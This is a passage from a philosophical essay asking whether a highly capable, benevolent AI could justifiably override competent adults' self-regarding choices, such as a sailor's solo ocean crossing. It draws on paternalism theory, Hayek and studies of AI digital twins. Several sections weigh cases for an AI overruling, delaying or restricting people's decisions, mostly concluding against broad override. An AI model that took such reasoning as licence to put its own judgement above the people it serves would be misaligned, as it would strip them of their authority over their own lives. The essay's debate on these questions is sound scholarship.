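With these numbers, overriding her is better than leaving her alone only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, an override is worth 89, but giving her the AI's information is better still, because her informed choice is worth 95. Even a perfect AI could get no more than 90 by overriding her. Informing her will not always work so well. If it raised *q* only to 0.85, her own choice would be worth 85, and the override, at 89, would again be better.

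Even defenders of hard paternalism generally want to try milder methods first. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, sets seven conditions for overriding a competent person, including that no morally preferable and less restrictive alternative would achieve the aim and that interfering prevents more harm than it causes.

The sailor can weigh the AI's reasons or simply take its word. If she takes its word, she will be right as often as it is, and nobody will have forced her. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns against letting an AI's verdict replace one's own reasons, even if the AI is more reliable. A doctor who defers in this way comes to depend on conclusions she does not understand, and may think the AI infallible when it has missed something relevant. The AI assumed here would rarely mislead the sailor like this, but she might find it hard to tell it from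 one that only seemed as good.

The table counts *c* for every decision the AI takes over, even when it picks what she would have picked anyway. The AI could instead let her choose and step in only when it disagreed. Suppose there are two options, and she and the AI make their mistakes independently. Without the AI's information, she disagrees with it about 30 times in 100, and each override gains her about 95 on average before subtracting *c*. With that information, she disagrees only about 6 times in 100, but the AI is right in 84% of those disagreements, so each override still gains her about 68 on average. Telling her first therefore prevents about four-fifths of the overrides, but *c* would have to be above 68 to rule out the rest.

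Better knowledge is a reason to inform people before forcing them, and whether force is justified after that depends on *c*. If *c* is zero, the slightest advantage in judgement justifies taking over, and if *c* is greater than *B*, no advantage does. Pope describes how the philosopher Joel Feinberg changed his view in the 1980s. Feinberg first held that a person's autonomy always takes precedence over her good, but later conceded that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely if ever enough to prevail. In the model, this is a move from an infinite *c* to a very large one. Besides frustration and the cost of enforcement, *c* may include the loss of individuality and the disrespect involved in overriding someone, both of which need separate arguments.

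### Facts about means and judgements about ends

The model assumes that there is a right choice, which the AI and the person are both trying to find. This assumption is easiest to accept when they disagree only about means. Conly thinks that people usually know their ends but often choose bad means to them. She would allow coercion to stop an activity if the activity conflicts with people's long-term ends as they themselves judge them, the coercion works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no reasonable alternative is more effective. On these grounds she would ban cigarettes. Sunstein replied that it is easy to mistake an unusual end for a bad choice of means. Someone who keeps putting off a diet may simply care more about good meals than about losing weight.

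The sailor's choice involves both facts and a judgement about what matters. Let the rest of her life ashore be worth *L*, and let a completed crossing add *V*. If she sails, she has a 95% chance of getting *L* + *V* and a 5% chance of losing everything. Sailing is better for her if 0.95(*L* + *V*) > *L*, so the crossing must add more than one-nineteenth of the value of the rest of her life. The AI can tell her that the risk is 5%, and she has no good reason to dispute it. Whether it can also tell her how *V* compares with *L* depends on what *V* and *L* measure.

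If *V* measures how happy she will be, the comparison is a fact about her future, and the AI knows it better than she does. If *V* measures what she would want with full information and a clear head, the AI may know that too, provided there is a single answer. Rizzo and Whitman doubt that there always is. Someone who is sometimes patient and sometimes impatient could become consistent by always being patient, always being impatient, or settling somewhere in between, and her inconsistency does not show which of these she really wants. If *V* measures how much a solo crossing is worth in a human life, she may still disagree with the AI after accepting all its predictions.

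Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, reads Mill in a way that fits this kind of disagreement. Riley rejects Turner's reading because Mill plainly knew that competent people make foolish and even contemptible choices about their own lives, and that others could sometimes choose better for them. On Riley's reading, Mill lets each person choose by her own criteria, even if the result is not the best for her. Mill wrote that a person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. The sailor is therefore the best judge of her good as she conceives it. Other people may need to give her public information, such as the condition of a bridge or the forecast for a crossing, but she may then do whatever she judges her good requires.

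Riley's version holds up better against the AI than Turner's does because it relies on a person's right to choose, not on her knowing more than the AI. The AI might predict what she will decide her good is. It might also notice that she has misapplied her own criteria, for instance by picking a busy shipping route when she wants solitude. It could point this out, but Mill, on Riley's reading, would still let her go ahead, because her right covers even imprudent choices of this kind.

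Riley uses Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures to make the right absolute. Riley argues that the pleasure of security that comes with having such rights is infinitely more valuable than any pleasure others could gain by violating them. If that is correct, no gain in ordinary pleasure can outweigh *c*, however good the AI's judgement is. But the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore rejected the theory of pleasure behind this ranking. Anyone who gives liberty a large but finite value still has to compare it with what the AI could save.

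### Knowledge that a ruler cannot collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave another reason to doubt that any central authority could know enough. He argued that the facts needed to plan an economy are always scattered among people who each know some "particular circumstances of time and place", like a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a planner, because compiling them means lumping together things whose differences may matter. Only individuals know how important their various ends are to them. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning its owner cannot easily put it into words. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a manager who has a rough sense of how fast she could raise production and how that would affect morale, but could not explain it to anyone else.

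Hayek's planner depended on reports, but an AI could observe people directly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI is turning much local and tacit knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy. Once, perhaps only a shopkeeper knew that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such things from its sales records. Other systems work out experts' rules of thumb from transcripts and recordings of their eye movements. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think rare situations and highly idiosyncratic preferences will be harder to capture, though they expect AI to make progress on rare situations too. The sailor's reasons for wanting to cross alone may be this idiosyncratic, so a real AI might understand her only after it understood most other people, although the assumed AI already understands her.

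Even if knowledge can be centralised, there must be a further reason to centralise decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a firm with a head office and two local managers, in which the main reason for central control is coordination. In the model, *λ* is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the head office directs all the firm's assets together, and *α* is the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that she could realise without the head office. Once the head office can hold the local knowledge, central control is certain to produce more if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet this condition.

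A self-regarding choice needs little coordination with other people's choices, so *λ* is close to 1, and the condition cannot hold when *λ* is exactly 1. This does not prove that individuals should keep such choices, because central control can sometimes be better even when the condition fails. But the argument for central control, which works well for a chain of shops, gives little support to an AI making self-regarding choices for people, such as whether to go sailing.

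Some knowledge of what is good for people does not exist until they choose. Glod says in *Why Libertarians Should Reject State Paternalism* that people often discover what is good for them by trying things, and that their preferences are often not fixed beforehand. An out-of-character choice may be a lapse or the start of a new way of living. Reading the person's mind might not reveal which it is, because their preferences may not be settled yet.

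The assumed AI could answer part of this. If the sailor would find out in mid-ocean that she hates solitude, it can predict that and tell her now. It has more difficulty if the choice itself will shape what she wants. Suppose it correctly forecasts that if she sails she will be glad she did, and that if she stays she will take up gardening and be just as glad she stayed. Neither forecast shows which life is better for her. Somebody has to choose, and once the AI has shared both forecasts with her, it is no better placed to do so than she is.

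Hayek admitted that much of the case for freedom rests on ignorance. In *The Case for Freedom* (Foundation for Economic Education, 1960), he wrote that if there were omniscient men "there would be little case for liberty". Econlib (2017) called this an overstatement and argued that a strong case for freedom would remain even if everyone knew all their future wants. But Hayek also wrote that liberty would make complete foresight impossible, since free people keep doing unforeseen things and adopting new goals. A ruler could therefore make its forecasts more accurate by allowing people to do less. Hayek imagined a society that permitted only what the best available knowledge recommended. It might learn to avoid every disappointment and then stop progressing, because nothing would happen that anyone could learn from.

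MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar's economic model of a similar danger. In the model, people who learn about their own problems also add to general knowledge. AI agents reduce their incentive to learn, and in the worst case society's useful general knowledge gradually disappears. The model does not involve force, but people have even less reason to learn how to make choices that an AI will override. The AI might make some of the missing discoveries by running its own experiments, but otherwise its knowledge would go out of date. If it kept every solo sailor ashore for a generation, for example, it would have to base its forecasts about solo ocean crossings on data from older boats and an earlier generation of sailors.

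## How well AI can predict what a person wants

Current AI systems can predict many of a person's survey answers given enough information about that person, and in one study they predicted patients' wishes about resuscitation better than the patients' partners did. Nobody has shown that AI can judge what is good for a person better than that person can. Most of the research tests only whether AI can predict what someone will say or choose, but an AI that overrides people has to be right about their interests.

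### Digital twins

Researchers make a "digital twin" of a person by giving a language model information about her and asking it to answer questions as she would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and answered them again two weeks later. The first version of the study reported that the twins matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own the second time.

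The 85% figure sounds better than it is, because guessing the most common answer every time would score about 75% on the same scale. In a later revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, got 72.8% of the answers right when given both the interview and other survey answers. Guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. It is fairer to say that the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two rates.

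Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for the same purpose. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and views, and held back 88 of them to test the AI twins. The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people who answered the same questions again and 59.2% for random guessing.

One of the held-back questions was close to the sailor's problem. A vaccine prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, but the vaccine kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, and only 4% of their twins did, so the twins must have been wrong about at least 41% of the people. Some who refused may have miscalculated. Others may have thought they would not catch the flu, or that dying from something they had chosen to take was worse than dying from an illness. An AI that relied on the twins would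 have concluded that nearly everyone wanted the vaccine.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with people from the same dataset, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 measures. The twins were hardly more accurate than a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and religion.

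| Study | Nothing known about the person | Demographic facts only | Full information | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 59.2% (random guessing) | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 73.4% (same prompt for everyone) | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the first study counts exact matches and the other two give partial credit for near misses.

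Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins distinguished people, by correlating people's answers with their twins' answers to the same question. The average correlation was about 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Full information helped, as demographic facts alone gave only 0.145. This correlation can improve even when accuracy does not. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. With full information it might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

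The two groups' results differ partly because the groups asked different kinds of questions. General Social Survey questions are mostly about attitudes, and a long interview about someone's life gives many clues to those. Peng and colleagues often asked about new situations that their participants' earlier answers gave few clues to. The choice of model probably explains less of the difference, since Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation with any setup was 0.23.

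Even in the more favourable study, by Park and colleagues, the twins did badly at predicting how people would play five economic games for real money. In one game, for example, people decided how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins' predictions stayed too close to the choice that earned the most money, and interviews and surveys did not correct this. An AI ruler would have to predict what people do as well as what they say, so this is a serious weakness.

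### Unusual people

High average accuracy can hide large errors about a few people. Suppose 95 people in 100 would never cross an ocean alone and five would. A model that predicts "no" for everybody is 95% accurate but wrong about all five who would. Those five are also the people a benevolent AI ruler would be most likely to stop.

Real digital twins make a milder version of this mistake. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were imitating. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores, with a separate check for people with unusually low or high scores. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to what they would have been for anyone, and the paper concluded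 that a low average error was not evidence that a model had captured the individual.

Better information can reduce this problem. Park and colleagues' best-informed twins matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts were closer to the generic simulation. Peng and colleagues had found twins less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. In Park and colleagues' newer study, these gaps in accuracy were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answered. The twins' answers still varied less than people's.

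### Predicting what patients would want

Doctors already need to predict people's wishes when a patient is unconscious or too ill to decide. They usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. To test relatives' accuracy, researchers describe a medical crisis to someone who is well, ask whether she would want treatment, and separately ask her relative to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people. Relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did not significantly help.

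*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further, saying surrogates are no more reliable than chance. A score of 68% is better than tossing a coin, but it may be no better than guessing what most people want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates predicted the refusal for only one of the five patients who would have declined the drug.

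In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would infer an incapacitated patient's wishes from what similar people want. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on her age, race or income. In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would be a language model fine-tuned on material the patient had produced, such as her social media posts.

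The tests so far are of simpler systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* trained three models to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, one using demographic data, one using the kind of data found in health records, and one using more detail about the person's preferences. All three did better than the person's partner, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* reports that GPT-4, an older language model, predicted choices between treatments with 69.9% accuracy, though it did much better for some respondents than others. The test in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of people who had had cancer, who may be more predictable than real patients.

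A score of around 70% could justify consulting an algorithm when a patient cannot speak and her relatives are no better at guessing, but not overruling a patient who can speak. Even a perfect prediction of what a patient said while healthy might be out of date. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could have predicted.

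### Predicting a choice and knowing what is good

A perfect twin of the sailor would always choose what she chose, so it would never have a reason to override her. To override her for her own good, the AI must disagree with her and be right. Its score for predicting her choices doesn't measure how often that would happen.

Relying on an imperfect twin is worse than asking her. Suppose she has two options and picks the better one 70% of the time, and the twin matches her choice 73% of the time whether or not she is right. The twin picks the better option when it matches a good choice or fails to match a bad one, which happens 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 of the time, or about 59%. In the earlier model of when overriding her is worthwhile, this puts *p* below *q*, so letting the twin decide would leave her worse off even if overriding her had no other downside.

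Twins' mistakes follow a pattern, though. Twins tend to answer factual questions and do calculations more accurately than the people they imitate, so someone could argue that a twin gives the answer a person would give if she were thinking clearly. Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins might be "improved" humans, and Peng and colleagues suggest that they may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. This is plausible when a question has a correct answer, such as how many African countries are in the United Nations. The vaccine question may not have one, and the twin's answer doesn't show whether the twin has corrected a mistake or replaced the person's values with its own.

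MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing that standard economic models recommend. Those models are a reasonable guide to how to reach a financial goal, but they assume what the goal is. Even by the models' standard, some of the advice was poor, such as telling people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending too sharply when they had savings to live on.

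### Whether people do better when AI decides

The most direct test would compare how people's lives go when they follow an AI and when they decide for themselves. No published trial seems to have done this for important personal choices, but several have measured part of it.

The largest study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), is by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, but they were no better off than the control group on a combined measure of mood and well-being. Giving the AI personal information about them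 made them slightly more likely to follow its advice and slightly improved their well-being, though not beyond the control group's.

This is evidence against large, quick benefits from a single conversation with a model that is now old. It does not show that people would have chosen better alone, since the control group also talked to an AI and often got advice from it. Two weeks is too soon to judge a career change.

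Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared what AI agents chose with what people had chosen. They asked GPT-4o which of two Facebook pages a user would prefer, when the user already followed both. It tended to pick the more popular page. Telling it about the user weakened this tendency, but then its choices covered a narrower range of topics than the user's own. In a second experiment, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts. An agent that knew nothing about them again picked more popular items than they did, while a personalised agent picked less popular ones. Neither experiment measured whether people enjoyed the AI's choices, so a person might have been happier with its narrower selection.

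People can also regret letting an AI act even when it does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave an AI agent five tasks and generally rated its work as successful, but some were unhappy that it had acted without asking. "It was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf," one wrote. Regret was strongest for the email task, which also had the lowest success rating, so the quality of the work may explain part of it. The study is small, but it suggests an AI could satisfy someone's preferences about the outcome and still go against their preferences about who decides.

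Later satisfaction is also an unreliable measure because using an AI can change what people think of it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships every day for five days. How useful people found the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT daily for 28 days and asked before and after whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. The support was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they had not. An AI ruler could therefore raise its approval by getting people used to it, without making better decisions.

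### What a stronger system might change

A stronger model would probably make better use of the same information, but the information itself may limit accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on all the information the twins had, plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its predictions still had a correlation below 0.29 with people's answers. Longer interviews of the same kind may not add much either. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An AI that observed people's daily lives might learn things that no questionnaire covers.

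An AI model could predict a person's answers more accurately than her own earlier answers do. Suppose a woman gives her settled answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten and slips the other time. If she answers twice, her answers will match 82% of the time, but a model that always gave her settled answer would match her 90% of the time. Whenever they disagreed, the model's answer would be the one she usually gives. Such a model could be useful for prompting her to check whether she meant what she had just said, but its accuracy would not show whether her settled view was good for her.

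To learn that, an AI would need evidence about how choices turn out. Researchers could record what each volunteer plans to do and what the AI recommends. When the two differ, they could ask a randomly chosen half of those volunteers to follow the recommendation. Comparing the two groups years later would show whether following the AI led to better outcomes. Volunteers willing to let chance decide probably care less about the choice than the sailor does, so a good result for them might not apply to her.

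## Soft paternalism and the comparison of humans with children

Soft paternalism may not be a safe rule to give a powerful AI. It would let the AI stop people who did not know what they were doing and require it to leave everyone else alone. But an AI that always knows something relevant that the chooser does not could describe almost any choice as uninformed. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, called soft paternalism morally uncontroversial and no longer of serious theoretical interest. That is a fair view of soft paternalism by human officials, who often know only a little more than the people they stop.

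### When a choice is voluntary enough

Joel Feinberg did the most to develop the rule. In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) argued that the state may stop self-harming conduct only if the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or the state needs to check whether it is voluntary. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, lists the conditions that Feinberg later set for a perfectly voluntary choice. The chooser must be competent, free from coercion and subtle manipulation, and neither ignorant nor mistaken, and nothing, such as strong emotion or lack of time, may be distorting her judgement.

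Hardly any choice meets all these conditions, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough". He set a higher standard for greater risks and for irreversible harms. For example, someone who has drunk two glasses of wine can still choose a film, but a surgeon should not accept her consent to an irreversible operation that evening.

A choice can be voluntary without being sensible. Feinberg thought that perfectly rational people could have desires that other equally rational people found unreasonable. A man who reaches for the salt, not knowing that the shaker contains poison, is not choosing to poison himself, so anyone may take it from him. A young man who knows the dangers of smoking and smokes because it looks stylish is making a voluntary choice. Arneson points out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the choice stays voluntary even if he will regret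 it when he is old, because on Feinberg's view the present self has authority over the future one. An AI might be very good at forecasting such regret, and a soft paternalist would want it to share the forecast with him, but could not use the regret itself as a reason to stop him from smoking.

Soft paternalism allows temporary interference because a bystander often cannot tell a mistake from a decision. Holding back someone who understood the danger delays her by ten minutes, while letting go of someone who didn't may lead to her death. His uncertainty justifies holding her, so he must let go once he knows. An AI that holds the sailor's boat should therefore be able to say what it is checking and what answer would release her, since a check that no answer can satisfy is a ban. If the AI can tell at once that she understands the risk, it has less excuse for a delay than a human official would.

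### If voluntariness requires knowing what the AI knows

Grill changes Mill's bridge case so that the walker is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge. She wants to live but has miscalculated. A bystander with the same information has thought about it more carefully and concludes that the bridge will probably collapse. Grill thinks the bystander plainly should stop her, and that Feinberg's theory implies otherwise because her choice is highly voluntary. Feinberg could reply that when death is likely, even a small mistake makes a choice not voluntary enough. Grill accepts that this reply makes the theory more reasonable, but the reply also means the walker's own good helps determine whether her choice deserves protection.

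It is hard to know how far soft paternalism would let an AI interfere with people's choices. The answer depends on how much a person must know before her choice counts as voluntary.

| What she must know | Which choices fail |
|---|---|
| Everything relevant that the AI knows | Nearly all, including most good ones |
| Enough that learning the rest would not change her mind | All those that the AI's facts would change |
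| What the main risks are and how large they are | Those she makes before anyone has told her |

The strictest standard is absurd, since someone who chose the best possible route across the ocean would fail it if she had not read every weather record. The middle standard is more appealing, but it gives the AI nearly as much power as hard paternalism would. In the earlier model, a person chose wrongly 30 times in 100. If all her mistakes came from missing facts, the AI could override all 30 choices and call each override soft. Only choices she would stand by after learning everything would be protected from override. Arneson notes that setting the standard of voluntariness too high makes soft paternalism trivial as a defence of self-determination.

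The least demanding standard is the most defensible. A patient who agrees to an operation should know that it kills one person in fifty, but she does not need to understand the chemistry of the anaesthetic. Suppose the AI finds a hairline crack in the sailor's keel that raises her risk of death from 5% to 40%. She agreed to a 5% risk, not a 40% one, so the AI may hold the boat until it has told her, but she does not have to follow its stress calculations. Under this standard, an AI that learns more has more to tell people but gains no general power to override them.

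If she hears the figure and doesn't believe it, she is like Grill's walker, because she is denying the danger instead of accepting it. A strict soft paternalist could still say that she is mistaken about a material fact. She might answer that she knows the AI is almost always right and has decided to bet against it. That is a good answer if she really sees it as a bet, but not if she is convinced that the keel is sound. So soft paternalism would give the AI some real power over people who reject its warnings. How much would depend on how often people disbelieve a reliable adviser, which might not be very often.

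### Arneson's objection

A test of voluntariness can become a test of good judgement in another way. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism against Feinberg's weaker version. He objected that strict standards of voluntariness confuse voluntary choice with rational choice. Under such standards, a rash decision does not count as the person's own, so others may interfere whenever she acts against her interests. But people can be rash by character. In his later essay, Arneson imagines a man who impulsively decides to race his car along a winding, foggy road, and who may be acting exactly like the person he is and wants to be.

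Arneson also uses against Feinberg his comparison of a person's authority over her life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. Nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico to stop its government from adopting policies based on demonstrably false theories. If sovereignty includes the right to mismanage one's affairs, it is hard to see why a person should lose it by choosing carelessly.

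By the time of this later essay, Arneson had reversed his position and was arguing that hard paternalism is sometimes right. He still thought that Feinberg gave voluntariness too much weight. A person can have an excellent life through luck without choosing carefully, or choose carefully every time and still meet disaster through bad luck. Pope, who also defends hard paternalism, argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

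The objection is strongest against the requirement that people choose calmly and after reflection. It is weaker against the conditions about coercion, manipulation and ignorance of the risk, because a person can meet those and still choose very foolishly. A sailor who has planned her crossing for a year meets all these conditions. A sailor who decides after a quarrel to leave tonight might not meet them all, and a soft paternalist could make her wait until morning. One night's delay is a small loss, but an AI that imposed a delay on every impulsive decision would force impulsive people to live like cautious ones.

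### Competence as a threshold or a comparison

Doctors and courts usually treat competence as a threshold. They ask whether a person has enough ability to make a particular decision, and if she does, it doesn't matter that the doctor is cleverer. The threshold can vary with the decision. *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* points out that a person may be competent to make some decisions but not others, and may lose competence in old age. The alternative is to treat competence as a comparison, so that the right to decide goes to whoever would decide best.

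The sailor passes the threshold test because she can navigate, understands what a 5% risk of death means, and can explain why she accepts it. She fails the comparative test because the AI would decide better. But under the comparative test, she would become competent again if somebody switched the AI off, although nothing about her would have changed. The AI would also become incompetent to run its own affairs as soon as someone built a better one. The comparative test therefore measures who is cleverest rather than whether someone can manage her own life.

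The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a more serious problem for the threshold view. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Future Incompetence* on Overcoming Bias, he writes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city, even though their abilities have not changed, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. Wikler asks whether people with enhanced intelligence could take away everyone else's rights for humanitarian reasons, and answers "In a word: yes." Hanson then asks paternalists who think that superior minds justify ruling others whether they would accept being ruled by people with greatly enhanced minds.

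Wikler's argument requires only a threshold of competence, provided the cleverer group can make life harder. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version, in which superenhanced beings set up institutions too complex for ordinary humans, much as adults have institutions in which children cannot take part. An AI could similarly replace the sailor's charts and radio with systems that only another AI could operate. She would then be unable to cross safely, but the AI would have caused the incompetence it was using as a reason to stop her. A city's majority can at least say that running everything at the pace of its slowest members would be a burden. A very capable AI would have a weaker excuse, because it could probably keep the old charts and radio channels going with little effort.

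### Children and "backward" societies

Mill excluded children from the harm principle because people who still need looking after "must be protected against their own actions". He accepted despotism over "backward" societies because in them "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", meaning under age. An AI might argue that, compared with itself, all of humanity is under age.

Mill's exclusion, however, ended once people could improve through free discussion, regardless of how they compared with anyone else, and he thought that all the nations he was writing about had reached that point long ago. Someone who can listen to a forecast and change her plans passes this test, however much cleverer the forecaster is. Even if some of an AI's reasons are too complicated for any human to follow, an AI with a good record could still persuade people, who often accept conclusions they cannot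 check, as passengers do when a pilot tells them the weather is too bad to fly.

The history of Mill's exclusion of "backward" peoples is another reason for caution. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and his argument justified that kind of government. The rulers decided which peoples were backward and when they had stopped being so. This is a strong reason not to let any real AI system, or the company that built it, decide whether the people it governs are mature, though it does not count against an AI that is assumed to be accurate and benevolent.

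Parents prepare their children to manage without them, so parental authority is supposed to end. An AI's authority over adults would have no natural end, because the gap in ability might never close. The gap might even widen. Feinberg warned that adults whom the state treats as children "will come in time to be like children". Nearly all adults were once under parental authority themselves, so it does not divide people permanently into those who decide and those who obey. Adults have also already reached the maturity that children are still approaching. This is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism towards a child, but on those who want to practise it towards an adult of sound mind.

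The AI's best reply could compare adults with teenagers rather than small children. Parents would stop a dying thirteen-year-old from doing something dangerous even if she had no adult life to prepare for, so preparing her for adulthood cannot be their only reason for overruling her. Yet a thirteen-year-old already has plans and values, and she loses something when her parents overrule her. Grill argues that her self-determination does not differ in kind from an adult's. If her parents may weigh her liberty against her good, it is unclear why the AI may not do the same with an adult, as long as it gives the adult's liberty more weight.

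Grill adds that a strict threshold has strange results. If two people attempt suicide in almost identical states of mind, but one is slightly better informed and just passes the threshold, then stopping that person is clearly wrong and stopping the other is clearly justified. Human officials can defend a sharp line on practical grounds, because they make mistakes and may abuse a vaguer rule. The AI is assumed to have neither fault, so it can't rely on this defence.

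This reply seriously challenges an absolute ban on paternalism, but it supports much less than the general authority a parent has. An AI that gave great weight to adults' liberty would intervene only when the stakes were high and the liberty at issue was minor. It might fasten a forgetful driver's seat belt, but it would not stop the sailor's crossing, which is central to the life she wants. Anyone who thinks the AI may never override a competent adult needs to explain why her authority over her own life should never be weighed against her good, and the idea of voluntariness does not explain this.

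### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has compared the relationship he wants between AI and humans to that between a mother and her baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people after becoming far more intelligent than them. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

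Hinton's main concern was survival. A mother who loves her baby will not want to get rid of it, and a maternal AI might feel the same about humanity. But a baby controls its mother only because she cannot ignore its crying. She still decides what it eats, when it sleeps and where it goes. An AI with this attitude would meet the assumption of benevolence and could still forbid the crossing. The mother of a grown-up daughter is a better model, since she may worry just as much but knows she has no right to stop her daughter from going.

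### Overriding someone for the sake of her ideal self

A benevolent AI might claim that it was only doing what the sailor would want if she were thinking clearly. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* develops this idea most carefully. External paternalism judges a person's values by a standard outside her, as when a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religious beliefs are mistaken. Internal paternalism judges them by her "true" or "ideal" self. Her true self consists of the fairly stable values that are most deeply hers, and the evidence for it is usually in her past. Her ideal self is who she would be with more imagination or more consistent values.

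Ben-Moshe's main example is Mr. R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days later, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He is mentally competent, but two years earlier he had considered this possibility and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Refusing his request would be internal paternalism, because the doctors would be relying on his own long-held values.

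Ben-Moshe's second test is whether the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating. If Mr. R. could accept it only after a blow to the head or some other irrational conversion, the intervention would be harder to justify. Ben-Moshe thinks an intervention that passes both tests may count as a broader form of soft paternalism, because it protects people from choices that are not fully their own.

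Ben-Moshe accepts that internal paternalism is still paternalism. It can justify delaying a choice, but not banning it permanently. If Mr. R. talks the matter through over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

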